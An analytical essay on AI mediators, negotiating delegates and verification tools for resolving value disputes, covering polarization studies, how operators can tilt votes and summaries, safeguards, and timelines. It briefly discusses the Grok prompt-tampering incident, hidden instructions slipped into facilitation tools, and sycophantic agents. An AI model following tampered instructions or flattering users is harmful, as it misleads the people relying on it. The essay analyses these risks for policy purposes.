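How much people would lose by letting an AI agent talk for them depends on the conversation they would otherwise have had. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) argues that talking to a supporter of the other party can reduce dislike, depending on the topic. According to a later summary of the experiments, people who described their perfect day to each other became less hostile, while people who debated their disagreements did not. A user whose agent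 spared her a bitter argument might therefore lose nothing. The greater loss would be the casual talk before and after a meeting, which an agent has no reason to arrange.

AI might also make people less inclined to seek out human company. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Users of flattering AI came to find dealing with other people harder and less rewarding. But the studies looked at close relationships, and nobody has compared opponents who negotiated through delegates with opponents who met in person, so the idea that delegates harden factions remains a conjecture.

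It also assumes that the opponents would have met, which many would go to some trouble to avoid. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had Americans choose between talking about immigration with a supporter of the other party for three minutes and thinking about their own death for varying lengths of time. On average, they found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death. When a chatbot played the other party's supporter, the figure fell to 5.06 minutes. If two people would never have spoken, a pair of delegates gives them some contact.

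### Chatbots that speak for the other side

Lira Luttges and colleagues then tested whether talking to such a chatbot improved people's feelings about real opponents. In one of their five studies, Democrats talked for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican. Afterward, they rated Republicans at 29 on a 100-point warmth scale, compared with 17 among Democrats who had discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot or played a video game.

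The improvement seems to come partly from correcting false beliefs. Democrats had greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products. The chatbots also exaggerated the difference between the parties. On a five-point scale of environmental attitudes, real Republicans averaged 3.73 and the Republican chatbot scored 3.08, while real Democrats averaged 4.15 and the Democratic chatbot scored 4.58. But the Republican chatbot was closer to the truth than most Democrats' guesses. Delegates that exaggerated in the same way would do more harm, because they would negotiate on behalf of the people they misrepresented. A delegate that had interviewed its user should be more accurate than a chatbot given only a party label.

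Talking to a chatbot can reduce affective polarization without changing people's opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that claimed to belong to one of the two parties. When a chatbot from the other party agreed with them, affective polarization fell by 11% compared with when a chatbot from their own party agreed. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, it fell by 7%, mainly because they felt less warmly towards their own side. Neither conversation changed people's views on the issue, and they found both less satisfying.

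Conversations with chatbots have reduced polarisation and prejudice in some experiments. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments with 1,035 people. Some talked to a chatbot that argued against one of their most polarised views, while a control group talked to one about a non-political topic. Hearing counterarguments made people's opinions less extreme, even when the chatbot was blunt. When it also acknowledged their points and asked questions, they felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them and were more willing to talk to them. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had an AI hold the kind of long, personal conversation that some campaigners use to change attitudes, and prejudice fell slightly (d = −0.12).

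The gains in warmth have not lasted. They had disappeared when Kim and colleagues questioned people again at least four weeks later, and in Lira Luttges and colleagues' final study most of the effect had faded within a week. But a short-lived improvement may be enough to get people talking if the conversation happens right away. In another study by Lira Luttges's team, 67% of people who had talked about immigration with a chatbot from the other party chose to talk to a real member of that party immediately afterwards, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

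## Who gains if someone controls the tools?

The operator of an AI mediator can change what a group decides without persuading anyone or falsifying a vote. The tools could also shift power towards people who get them first or use them in secret. Safeguards can help, but each catches only some kinds of abuse.

### Where an operator can tilt the result

Suppose a government sets up a mediator to advise it on euthanasia, and privately wants to keep the ban. It has at least six opportunities to influence the advice:

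| What the operator controls | How it could favour the ban |
|---|---|
| The question | Ask how to protect patients from pressure, not whether they should be able to choose |
| The participants | Recruit mainly through organisations that oppose euthanasia |
| The candidate statements | Leave out the compromise that most people would accept |
| The aggregation rule | Require 75% support for any change in the law |
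| The model's instructions | Tell the model to stress the risks |
| The published summary | Describe the opponents' reasons at length and the supporters' in a sentence |

An honest operator has to make the same choices, and some could be reasonable. A 75% threshold, for example, might protect a minority. Tessler and colleagues point out that designers could adjust the Habermas Machine's aggregation rule to amplify minority voices. The machine checked for duplicate candidate statements, but had no special mechanism to make the candidates represent a range of views. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the machine highlight disagreement instead of consensus.

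An operator can also tilt a result by accident, as the facilitators in the charity study may have done. Participants can influence results too. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that strategically written contributions could sway models that write consensus statements, especially when opinion was evenly balanced.

### How the order of votes can decide the winner

In the earlier example of Maya, Omar and Ruth, whoever set the order of the votes could decide the law. An operator can do the same with a population of any size if its preferences form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups rank three proposals for governing AI:

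- The first group prefers A, then B, then C.
- The second prefers B, then C, then A.
- The third prefers C, then A, then B.

Two-thirds of the people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the operator holds two votes, the order determines the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
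| A against B | A | A against C | C |

Everyone votes honestly, the operator counts correctly, and the final winner always has a two-thirds majority.

Voters who see what is happening can vote tactically. With the first order, the second group ends up with A, which it likes least. If it votes for C instead of B in the first round, C goes on to beat A. But an operator who expects everyone to think ahead can change the order. If A meets C first, voters know that A would then beat B, while C would lose to B. The first vote is in effect a choice between A and B, so A wins. The operator needs a different order when voters think ahead, but still chooses the winner. And if software predicts people's votes from their written opinions, they have no chance to vote tactically at that stage.

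The Schulze rule gives the operator no order to manipulate, but all three victories here are equally large, so the rule produces a three-way tie. The winner then depends on how the operator breaks the tie.

Controlling the list of options is just as effective. Leaving out C makes A win, leaving out A makes B win, and leaving out B makes C win. This works even without a cycle. A proposal that would beat all the others wins an honest vote in any order, but it can't win if it isn't on the list. An AI mediator makes such an omission hard to notice, because participants see only a few of the statements the model could have written.

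An operator can exploit any of this only by knowing roughly what people want before choosing the procedure. A mediator that collects everyone's opinions first provides that information. One easy precaution is to publish the voting rule, the tie-break and the method for choosing candidate statements before anyone submits an opinion.

### Whose views the summary leaves out

Officials who receive thousands of comments may read only a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise public opinion in the United States. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions and trained a scoring model on people's ratings of AI summaries.

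To study minority views, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives. They asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries represented people who said yes less well than the others, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content. The summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the difference almost disappeared.

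The two methods mostly identified different people. Those who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly, though many of their views were common. People with unusual arguments often didn't realise their arguments were unusual. A summary could therefore neglect both groups.

These gaps are small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human judges (a correlation of about 0.48). Better instructions may also help. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes earlier work in which structured prompts improved coverage of minority opinions, though less consistently in smaller models.

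A British government tool did better in a test for demographic bias. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes the tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for AI and data science. The tool identifies the main themes in responses to a public consultation. After officials review the themes, it records which ones each response mentions.

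The evaluators compared the tool's record of 1,204 people's answers to three questions with human analysts' records. They found no evidence that the tool was systematically less accurate for any age, gender, ethnic or education group, for disabled people, or for people whose first language wasn't English. The few significant differences were small and favoured Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents over white ones.

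The test can't rule out bias. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they were probably comfortable with computers and written English. Only 11 were 70 or older, and only seven had no formal qualifications. The evaluators also didn't test for bias in the first stage, when the tool identifies themes. Working alone, it found about 75% of the themes that human analysts had found. If it misses a theme and the officials reviewing its work don't notice, the issue will be missing from the final figures, as if nobody had raised it.

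People's summaries can be wrong too. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* said the evaluation had found the tool systematically less accurate for some demographic groups. The evaluators had written that they assessed whether it was and found no evidence of this.

The models behind these tools also have political leanings. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, and all nine leaned the same way on eight of them. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models and found Gemini furthest to the right and GPT furthest to the left. According to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), the measured bias depends on the test. A model that gives left-wing answers to a questionnaire might still summarise a right-wing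 argument fairly, so developers need to test AI mediators on mediation tasks.

### Collusion and seizures of power

Users can abuse a tool even if its operator is honest. Forethought's warning about collusion and coups applies particularly to confidential tools.

Confidential verification could help a price-fixing cartel as well as an arms treaty, and a designer can't easily provide one use and prevent the other. A cartel's members have to find willing partners, agree on a price and make sure that nobody secretly undercuts it. An AI auditor could check each company's sales records and tell the others whether it had kept to the price, without showing them the records. The auditor would then delete the data, leaving investigators less evidence. Two countries could use the same technology to check that each was obeying an arms treaty without seeing the other's military secrets.

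Matchmaking tools create a similar problem. People plotting a coup risk approaching someone who will report them, and a private system that identified sympathisers could reduce that risk. It would help opponents of a dictator for the same reason. Forethought notes that tyrants have always tried to limit people's ability to form networks. Governments and companies can use such a system for surveillance if its information is widely available, but criminals can use it to collude if it is completely private. Forethought suggests filtering who can see what, but says it isn't sure how to handle the trade-off.

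A third example is what Forethought calls "charter tech", which would analyse constitutions and company rules to predict how people might exploit them. This could help legislators close loopholes, but it could also help someone use them to take over an institution.

A successful coup would damage deferral more than a biased summary would, because the winners could answer the postponed questions alone and lock in their answers.

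### Unequal access

Wealthy people and companies may also get the tools first. Forethought expects that tools for facilitation, arbitration and negotiation could need a lot of expensive computing power. Businesses have a commercial reason to pay for it, while governments, diplomats and the general public will probably adopt the tools more slowly.

A temporary lead in AI agents could have lasting effects. In Anthropic's market, people with weaker agents got slightly worse prices and mostly didn't notice. A company that had the better agent in thousands of contracts could use the profits to improve what it would get if talks failed, before any public negotiation over values began.

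Giving everyone the same tool may not be enough to equalize influence where some people have power over others. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 24 groups in South Korea, each with three senior members and one junior. Some groups had no AI. In others, an AI offered counterarguments, and in some of these it also reworded the junior's private messages and presented them as its own. Overall, 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preferences, and neither form of AI support changed this much. Juniors participated more when the AI passed on their messages, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors gave these messages less weight because the AI hid who had written them.

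### The case for building the tools anyway

Forethought still favours speeding up some versions of the tools, partly because it expects people to build them anyway. It argues that those who start early can influence which versions exist, how seriously developers take the risks and how soon the public gets access.

It also argues that some versions favour defence, meaning they help people resist abuse more than commit it. Small groups with a clear common interest already find it fairly easy to organise. For example, three companies can agree to fix a price much more easily than a million customers can organise a response. If coordination became easy for everyone, the customers might gain more than the companies.

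This depends on customers having the tools, and Forethought expects the public to get them late. For a while, the companies might have both their old advantage and the new technology. If the tools are inevitable, that is a good reason to influence their design, but a weaker reason to speed up the confidential ones, since doing so could cause harm sooner, before anyone has built defences. Forethought accepts that the balance of harms and benefits is an open question and says it hasn't seen a convincing analysis of which versions are best.

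It describes transparent facilitation as one of the safer options, with little potential for misuse. That is plausible if participants can also see how the operator sets the agenda. In the voting example, the operator would still have chosen the winner even if participants could read every message and check every count.

### What each safeguard would catch

| Safeguard | What it could catch | What it could miss |
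|---|---|---|
| Open code | An unfair voting order, counting rule or tie-break | Bias that the model learned in training |
| Independent audits | Errors that repeatedly affect the same group | One rigged decision among thousands |
| Competing mediators | A slant peculiar to one operator | A slant that all the mediators share |
| Published prompts | An instruction to favour one side | Bias that the model learned in training |
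| Human appeal | A mistake about a particular person or case | An unfair rule that the tool applied correctly |
| A right to leave | Terms that are worse than no deal | Unfair terms that are still better than no deal |

Open code helps only if the operator runs the published code. Forethought suggests using cryptography to guarantee this in important negotiations, but says the security such negotiations need isn't yet possible.

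Published prompts would have helped in a case involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's instructions, and it began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa (The Decoder, 2025). xAI said the change was unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI then promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

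People noticed because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. A mediator that gave slightly more weight to one side's arguments would attract less attention. Publishing its instructions might expose the bias, but readers can't always tell what effect an instruction will have. The Department for Transport found that minor changes to prompts altered the tool's results, so outsiders would need to run the system as well as read its instructions.

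Prompts also don't show what a model learned during training. Researchers disagree about where political bias comes from. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* suggests that some of it comes from the text used in a model's initial training. *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites evidence that geopolitical bias comes largely from the later training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour.

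Audits can detect bias from either source, but the auditors should be independent. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated a tool they had built themselves. The Incubator for AI did the same in *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covers another British government tool for analysing consultations. In that evaluation, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses, and the tool agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with each other. These results are useful, but an outside auditor would have less reason to overlook a problem.

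Forethought proposes auditing a random sample of an AI arbitrator's decisions. If the arbitrator gets 1% of cases wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. But if its operator rigs one case in 10,000, the same sample has only a 3% chance of including it. Decisions about the long-run future would be rare and extremely important, so auditors would have to examine every one.

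Participants could do some of the checking themselves. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analysed 4,322 responses to a European Union consultation on online consumer protection. The system attaches a word-for-word quotation to every topic it finds, and anyone can trace the quotation back to the original response, which makes invented opinions easy to spot. People can also look up their own response and see what the system missed, though a genuine quotation can still give a misleading impression of what most people think. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the Habermas Machine could similarly show people its predictions of how they would rank each statement and let them correct the mistakes.

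Comparing competing mediators, the test for genuine agreement suggested earlier, would reveal less on the eight issues where all nine models leaned the same way. The parties should also agree beforehand which mediators to use and what to do if the results differ. Otherwise, an operator could run several mediators and publish only the result it liked.

Appealing to a human works best when someone knows that a specific mistake has harmed them. In Forethought's design for arbitration, either side could pay a small fee to have the AI reconsider a case, then a larger fee to have a human review it, and could finally go to court. But these fees could deter poorer people. And since nobody broke a rule in the voting example, an appeal would help the losers only if the reviewer could question the order of the votes.

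How well the right to leave protects people depends on their disagreement point, which is what they would get without a deal. Someone who would get nothing may accept very unfair terms. People can leave a website or refuse to sign a contract, but nobody could opt out of a settlement that governed humanity's whole future. They would need the right to refuse it before it took effect, and enough power by then for their refusal to matter.

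## Will the tools be ready before the postponed questions must be decided?

People can use a tool, or refuse what it proposes, only if it exists before the decision takes effect. Companies are already deciding some questions about values. Others would arise only with much more capable AI, and a few could probably wait for decades. AI can help a group discuss a question today, but tools for high-stakes bargaining and for checking that a rival is keeping a promise are much further off. These tools will probably come too late for the earliest questions but could be ready for the latest ones, if nobody settles those first.

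### Which questions can wait

AI companies can't postpone deciding how their models behave, because a chatbot has to respond somehow when a user asks about euthanasia. The company can change that response later by retraining the model, but the choice affects everyone who asks in the meantime.

The question of how to treat digital minds (AI systems or simulated people that might have interests of their own) is less urgent if none exist yet. *Which questions can't we punt?* suggests postponing the details, such as how companies should respond to what AI systems report about themselves, unless large numbers of digital minds seem likely very soon. It still recommends that researchers ask now which decisions would be hard to undo. One commenter thinks the best reason to work on the subject today is to prevent bad norms from becoming fixed.

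The paper expects people to divide up distant galaxies, and enforce the division, only once they have far more AI advice. It would also postpone designing legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents, because nobody knows whether today's kinds of law will still matter by then.

| Question | When someone has to act | What could fix the answer early |
|---|---|---|
| How AI models should handle disputed moral subjects | Now | People and businesses come to rely on how the models behave |
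| How to treat digital minds | When AI systems might plausibly have interests | An industry grows up that depends on owning them |
| How to share resources in space | When someone can reach and use them | One country or company becomes able to take them all |

### Deadlines that nobody chose

The last column of the table describes lock-in, a decision or distribution of power that later people cannot reverse. Lock-in can end a postponement without anyone deciding to end it.

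Suppose governments agree in 2030 to decide in 2045 how digital minds should be treated. By 2040, companies are running billions of digital minds, pension funds have invested in those companies, and courts have treated these minds as ordinary software for a decade. When the conference opens in 2045, giving digital minds any rights would ruin some of the world's richest firms, and those firms can block it. To avoid this, governments would have had to decide sometime in the 2030s.

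A shift in power could do the same to the question of how to divide space. If one country gained an overwhelming military lead, the others would have nothing left to bargain with, even if no law had yet divided up the galaxies.

Lock-in can also happen gradually. A commenter on the same paper worries that people who deal every day with one widely used AI might drop customs and moral views that it discourages. If that happened before they discussed their values, nobody would be left to defend some positions, and a mediator that collected everyone's opinions would miss those positions.

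A tool therefore has to be ready while all the parties can still change the outcome, which may be long before the date they have set for deciding.

### Five stages of readiness

A tool can work in a laboratory and still be years from use in a treaty. Its readiness has five parts:

1. Capability: it does the task well under test conditions.
2. Security: it still works when someone tries to deceive it or steal its data.
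3. Trust: the parties believe that it is impartial.
4. Legal standing: courts or governments recognise what it produces.
5. Adoption: the people who make the decision actually use it.

Forethought assesses its proposed tools in similar terms, and finds them at very different points:

| Tool | What is possible now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Gathering a group's views and proposing statements | Protection against users who lie or slip in hidden instructions |
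| Negotiation | Experiments with low stakes | Security for high stakes, and agents that serve their users' real interests instead of pleasing them |
| Arbitration | Basic versions of reading contracts, taking evidence and explaining a ruling | Good judgement about conflicting evidence, provable neutrality, and recognition by courts |
| Oversight | Fairly reliable checks of records against public claims | Legal access to more records, and defences against institutions that falsify them |
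| Confidential verification | Prototypes, and possibly some commercial audits | Very high reliability |

Facilitation tools are the closest to being ready, although Camden's trial showed that even simple tools can fail in ordinary use. Arbitration tools could stall even after they start to work. People won't bind themselves to an AI's ruling on anything important until they are confident that the AI is impartial. They may also hesitate to rely on a contract that sends disputes to an AI until a court has enforced one. That can't happen until someone has a real dispute, loses, and appeals, and faster computers won't speed this up much. Forethought takes this as a reason to start early.

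### Why confidential verification is hard

Suppose two countries agree not to train AI systems above a certain size, but neither will let the other's inspectors into its data centres. They could jointly hire an AI auditor of the kind Forethought proposes. The auditor would answer the agreed questions, request any data that seemed to be missing, and report whether it had proper access and whether anyone had tried to mislead it.

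The country under inspection could try to fool the auditor with a convincing imitation of its records. Forethought suggests building prototypes to distinguish real environments from counterfeit ones and measuring how often they succeed. Each country also needs proof that the auditor is running the agreed program and isn't secretly sending data to the other side. One research project would be to find a way to show exactly what code is running on a computer that both parties have in front of them.

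Even an honest auditor would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose it inspects 1,000 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules, and it catches 99% of violations but wrongly accuses 1% of the innocent. It would make about ten false accusations for each true one. A company auditing its suppliers could tolerate this by checking each case by hand, but two rival powers might abandon their treaty after the first false accusation.

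Forethought guesses, with low confidence, that the first uses will be legal audits, financial audits and supply chain checks. It doubts that commercial demand alone will pay for the rest, because the work may need large investments up front and the benefits would be spread across society. It therefore wants governments and philanthropists to fund the rest.

### A simple timetable

Suppose an AI negotiator good enough for serious disputes first appears in 2027. If it then needs two years of testing and governments take three more to adopt it, it will be ready in 2032. The table shows what happens if some of these invented figures change:

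| Assumption | Ready | For a 2028 deadline | For a 2045 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2032 | 4 years late | 13 years early |
| AI halves the testing time | 2031 | 3 years late | 14 years early |
| The capability arrives in 2032 instead of 2027 | 2037 | 9 years late | 8 years early |

To meet the 2028 deadline, people would have to finish both testing and adoption within a year.

Long delays between invention and use are common. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mRNA vaccines. Scientists had proved the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines against COVID-19 arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. The example also shows that an emergency can shorten the delay, since most of it came before anyone urgently needed the vaccines.

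### How soon the decisions might come

Predictions of AI progress don't show when people will have to settle their disagreements about values, and they concern different milestones. *Which questions can't we punt?* guesses that far more research help will be available in 1.5 to 15 years, which could be well before or well after the tools in the timetable are ready.

Some people in the industry think the decisive period has already begun. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that what people do over the next year will greatly affect the future. He warned that upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, had recently warned that Congress had perhaps a year left to act.

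If the important decisions came only in 2050, tools ready in 2032 would be 18 years early. If Wang is right about the coming year, people will have to make do with facilitation tools. But neither AGI nor superintelligence is the deadline for every value question. Companies are already choosing how models behave, before AGI exists, and people might not divide up space until long after it does.

### Faster tools and slow institutions

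Optimists can reply that AI progress will speed up the development of the tools as well. An AI that can do research could write a mediator's software, look for its weaknesses and run thousands of practice negotiations in a day. Faster bargaining can also be profitable, and the research has some public support. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funding agency ARIA, argues that AI is already making it far easier to find partners, agree on terms and enforce them. He imagines AI agents that negotiate for people and check that others have kept their side of the agreement.

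A reply under *Which questions can't we punt?* makes the same case by analogy. People before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon.

Governments may not keep up, though. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that in four years AI went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Few governments could draft, pass and implement a major law in much less time.

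Adoption in diplomacy could be slower still. A company can try a negotiating agent on a small contract and drop it if it fails, but a foreign ministry would have to trust it with state secrets. Chinese and American negotiators would also have good reason to distrust an AI mediator built in the other's country.

A crisis might overcome this reluctance, as it did with vaccines. But governments that adopted a mediator in a hurry would probably skip the slow checks for steering and manufactured agreement, so they would have the tool in time but wouldn't know whether to trust its results.

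### The talks between the United States and China

The most important negotiations about AI in 2026 were between people. In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, even though they used different terms for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, by ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026), quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

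Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share methods of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked both countries to make sure AI always remains under human control.

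The two governments reached this agreement on a partly moral question without sharing a political philosophy. There is no public sign that an AI mediator, delegate or auditor played any part. Officials may have used chatbots to prepare, as many professionals now do, but AsiaOne's account of the results doesn't mention it.

The promise would also be very hard to check. To find out whether a human approved a strike, one country would need access to the other's most secret military systems. Confidential verification could in principle answer that question without revealing anything else about those systems, but nobody has a version that either military would trust.

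The two sides remained far apart on other subjects. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Three days earlier, his administration had tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen suggests that the leaders might start with farm trade, which is easier than AI or chips, to show results and build trust. A better mediator might have found more deals on chips, but much of that dispute is about which country will be stronger, and easier bargaining doesn't remove that conflict.

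### Calls to slow down

If the tools will be late, people could also try to extend the deadline by slowing AI development. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown and asked the US government to support an international effort to make one possible.

Two company heads went further on 30 November. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve its successors. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let the government halt the development of models too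 powerful to contain.

Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They presented this mainly as a matter of control, but it is also a proposal about what kind of future people should have. Someone who hopes superintelligence will end disease and poverty as soon as possible might reject such a limit even if it were safer. The companies are therefore proposing answers to one of the questions that were supposed to be postponed.

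The delays are short compared with the gap in the timetable. Even if each 90-day wait set all AI progress back by 90 days, moving a deadline from 2028 to 2032 would take about 16 of them. Anthropic's delay is meant for improving security and alignment, and nothing in that plan would produce a better mediator for disputes about values.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that has studied ways to slow AI development, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

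ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about acting alone. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies released their models later, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might not shrink. Limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

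If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could gain some time without a treaty. Gaining several years that way would be a much bigger gamble, and a treaty would be safer. But a treaty would need verification, which is one of the least developed tools on Forethought's list. People may therefore have to use the methods they already have, such as summits, human inspectors and satellite photographs, to gain the time to build better tools. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks this could be even harder than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

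### Building early, buying time and keeping decisions open

80,000 Hours favours speeding up the tools relative to more dangerous kinds of AI. It argues that getting good verification only a few months sooner could allow governments or companies to secure safety commitments before anyone builds a dangerous system. In the timetable above, a few months would make no difference if the deadline were in 2028, but could determine whether the tools are ready in time if it were in early 2032. Since nobody knows the date, a small speed-up might matter a great deal.

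It matters which part of the work people speed up. Companies will probably make negotiating agents more capable without encouragement, because customers will pay for it. They have less reason to run public trials, give courts a first test case or build a mediator that two hostile governments would both accept. Forethought suggests running an AI arbitrator alongside ordinary arbitration, with the human ruling still deciding the case. Lawyers could compare the two sets of rulings after a few hundred disputes.

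80,000 Hours accepts that such projects might bring AGI closer by adding to excitement and investment, but it thinks the effect would be tiny compared with the billions that companies already spend. It recommends that perhaps a few hundred people work on the tools for now, because it is unclear which projects would help.

Governments could also make early decisions easier to undo. A law on digital minds might expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it, and while it was in force it could forbid companies to create them in large numbers. This would keep the question open without requiring any new technology. It would work only while legislators were still free to let the law expire, so it would protect better against careless precedents than against a seizure of power.

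A comment on *Which questions can't we punt?* offers a way to decide how much work to leave for later. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will eventually do more than 100 times as much work on a question as people could do now, and a 50% chance that it will give no useful help in time. Work done today then keeps about half its value, because it matters mainly if the help doesn't come. If the chance of help is 90%, today's work keeps about a tenth of its value. On a common assumption about diminishing returns, people should cut their total work on the question to the same fraction. Even someone fairly confident in the tools should therefore not leave everything to them.

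According to the reply, the arithmetic is correct, and it also implies that people should design today's work for a future where AI help comes too late, because that is where the work matters most. A group drafting rules on digital minds, for example, would write them for officials who have to apply them without an AI mediator.
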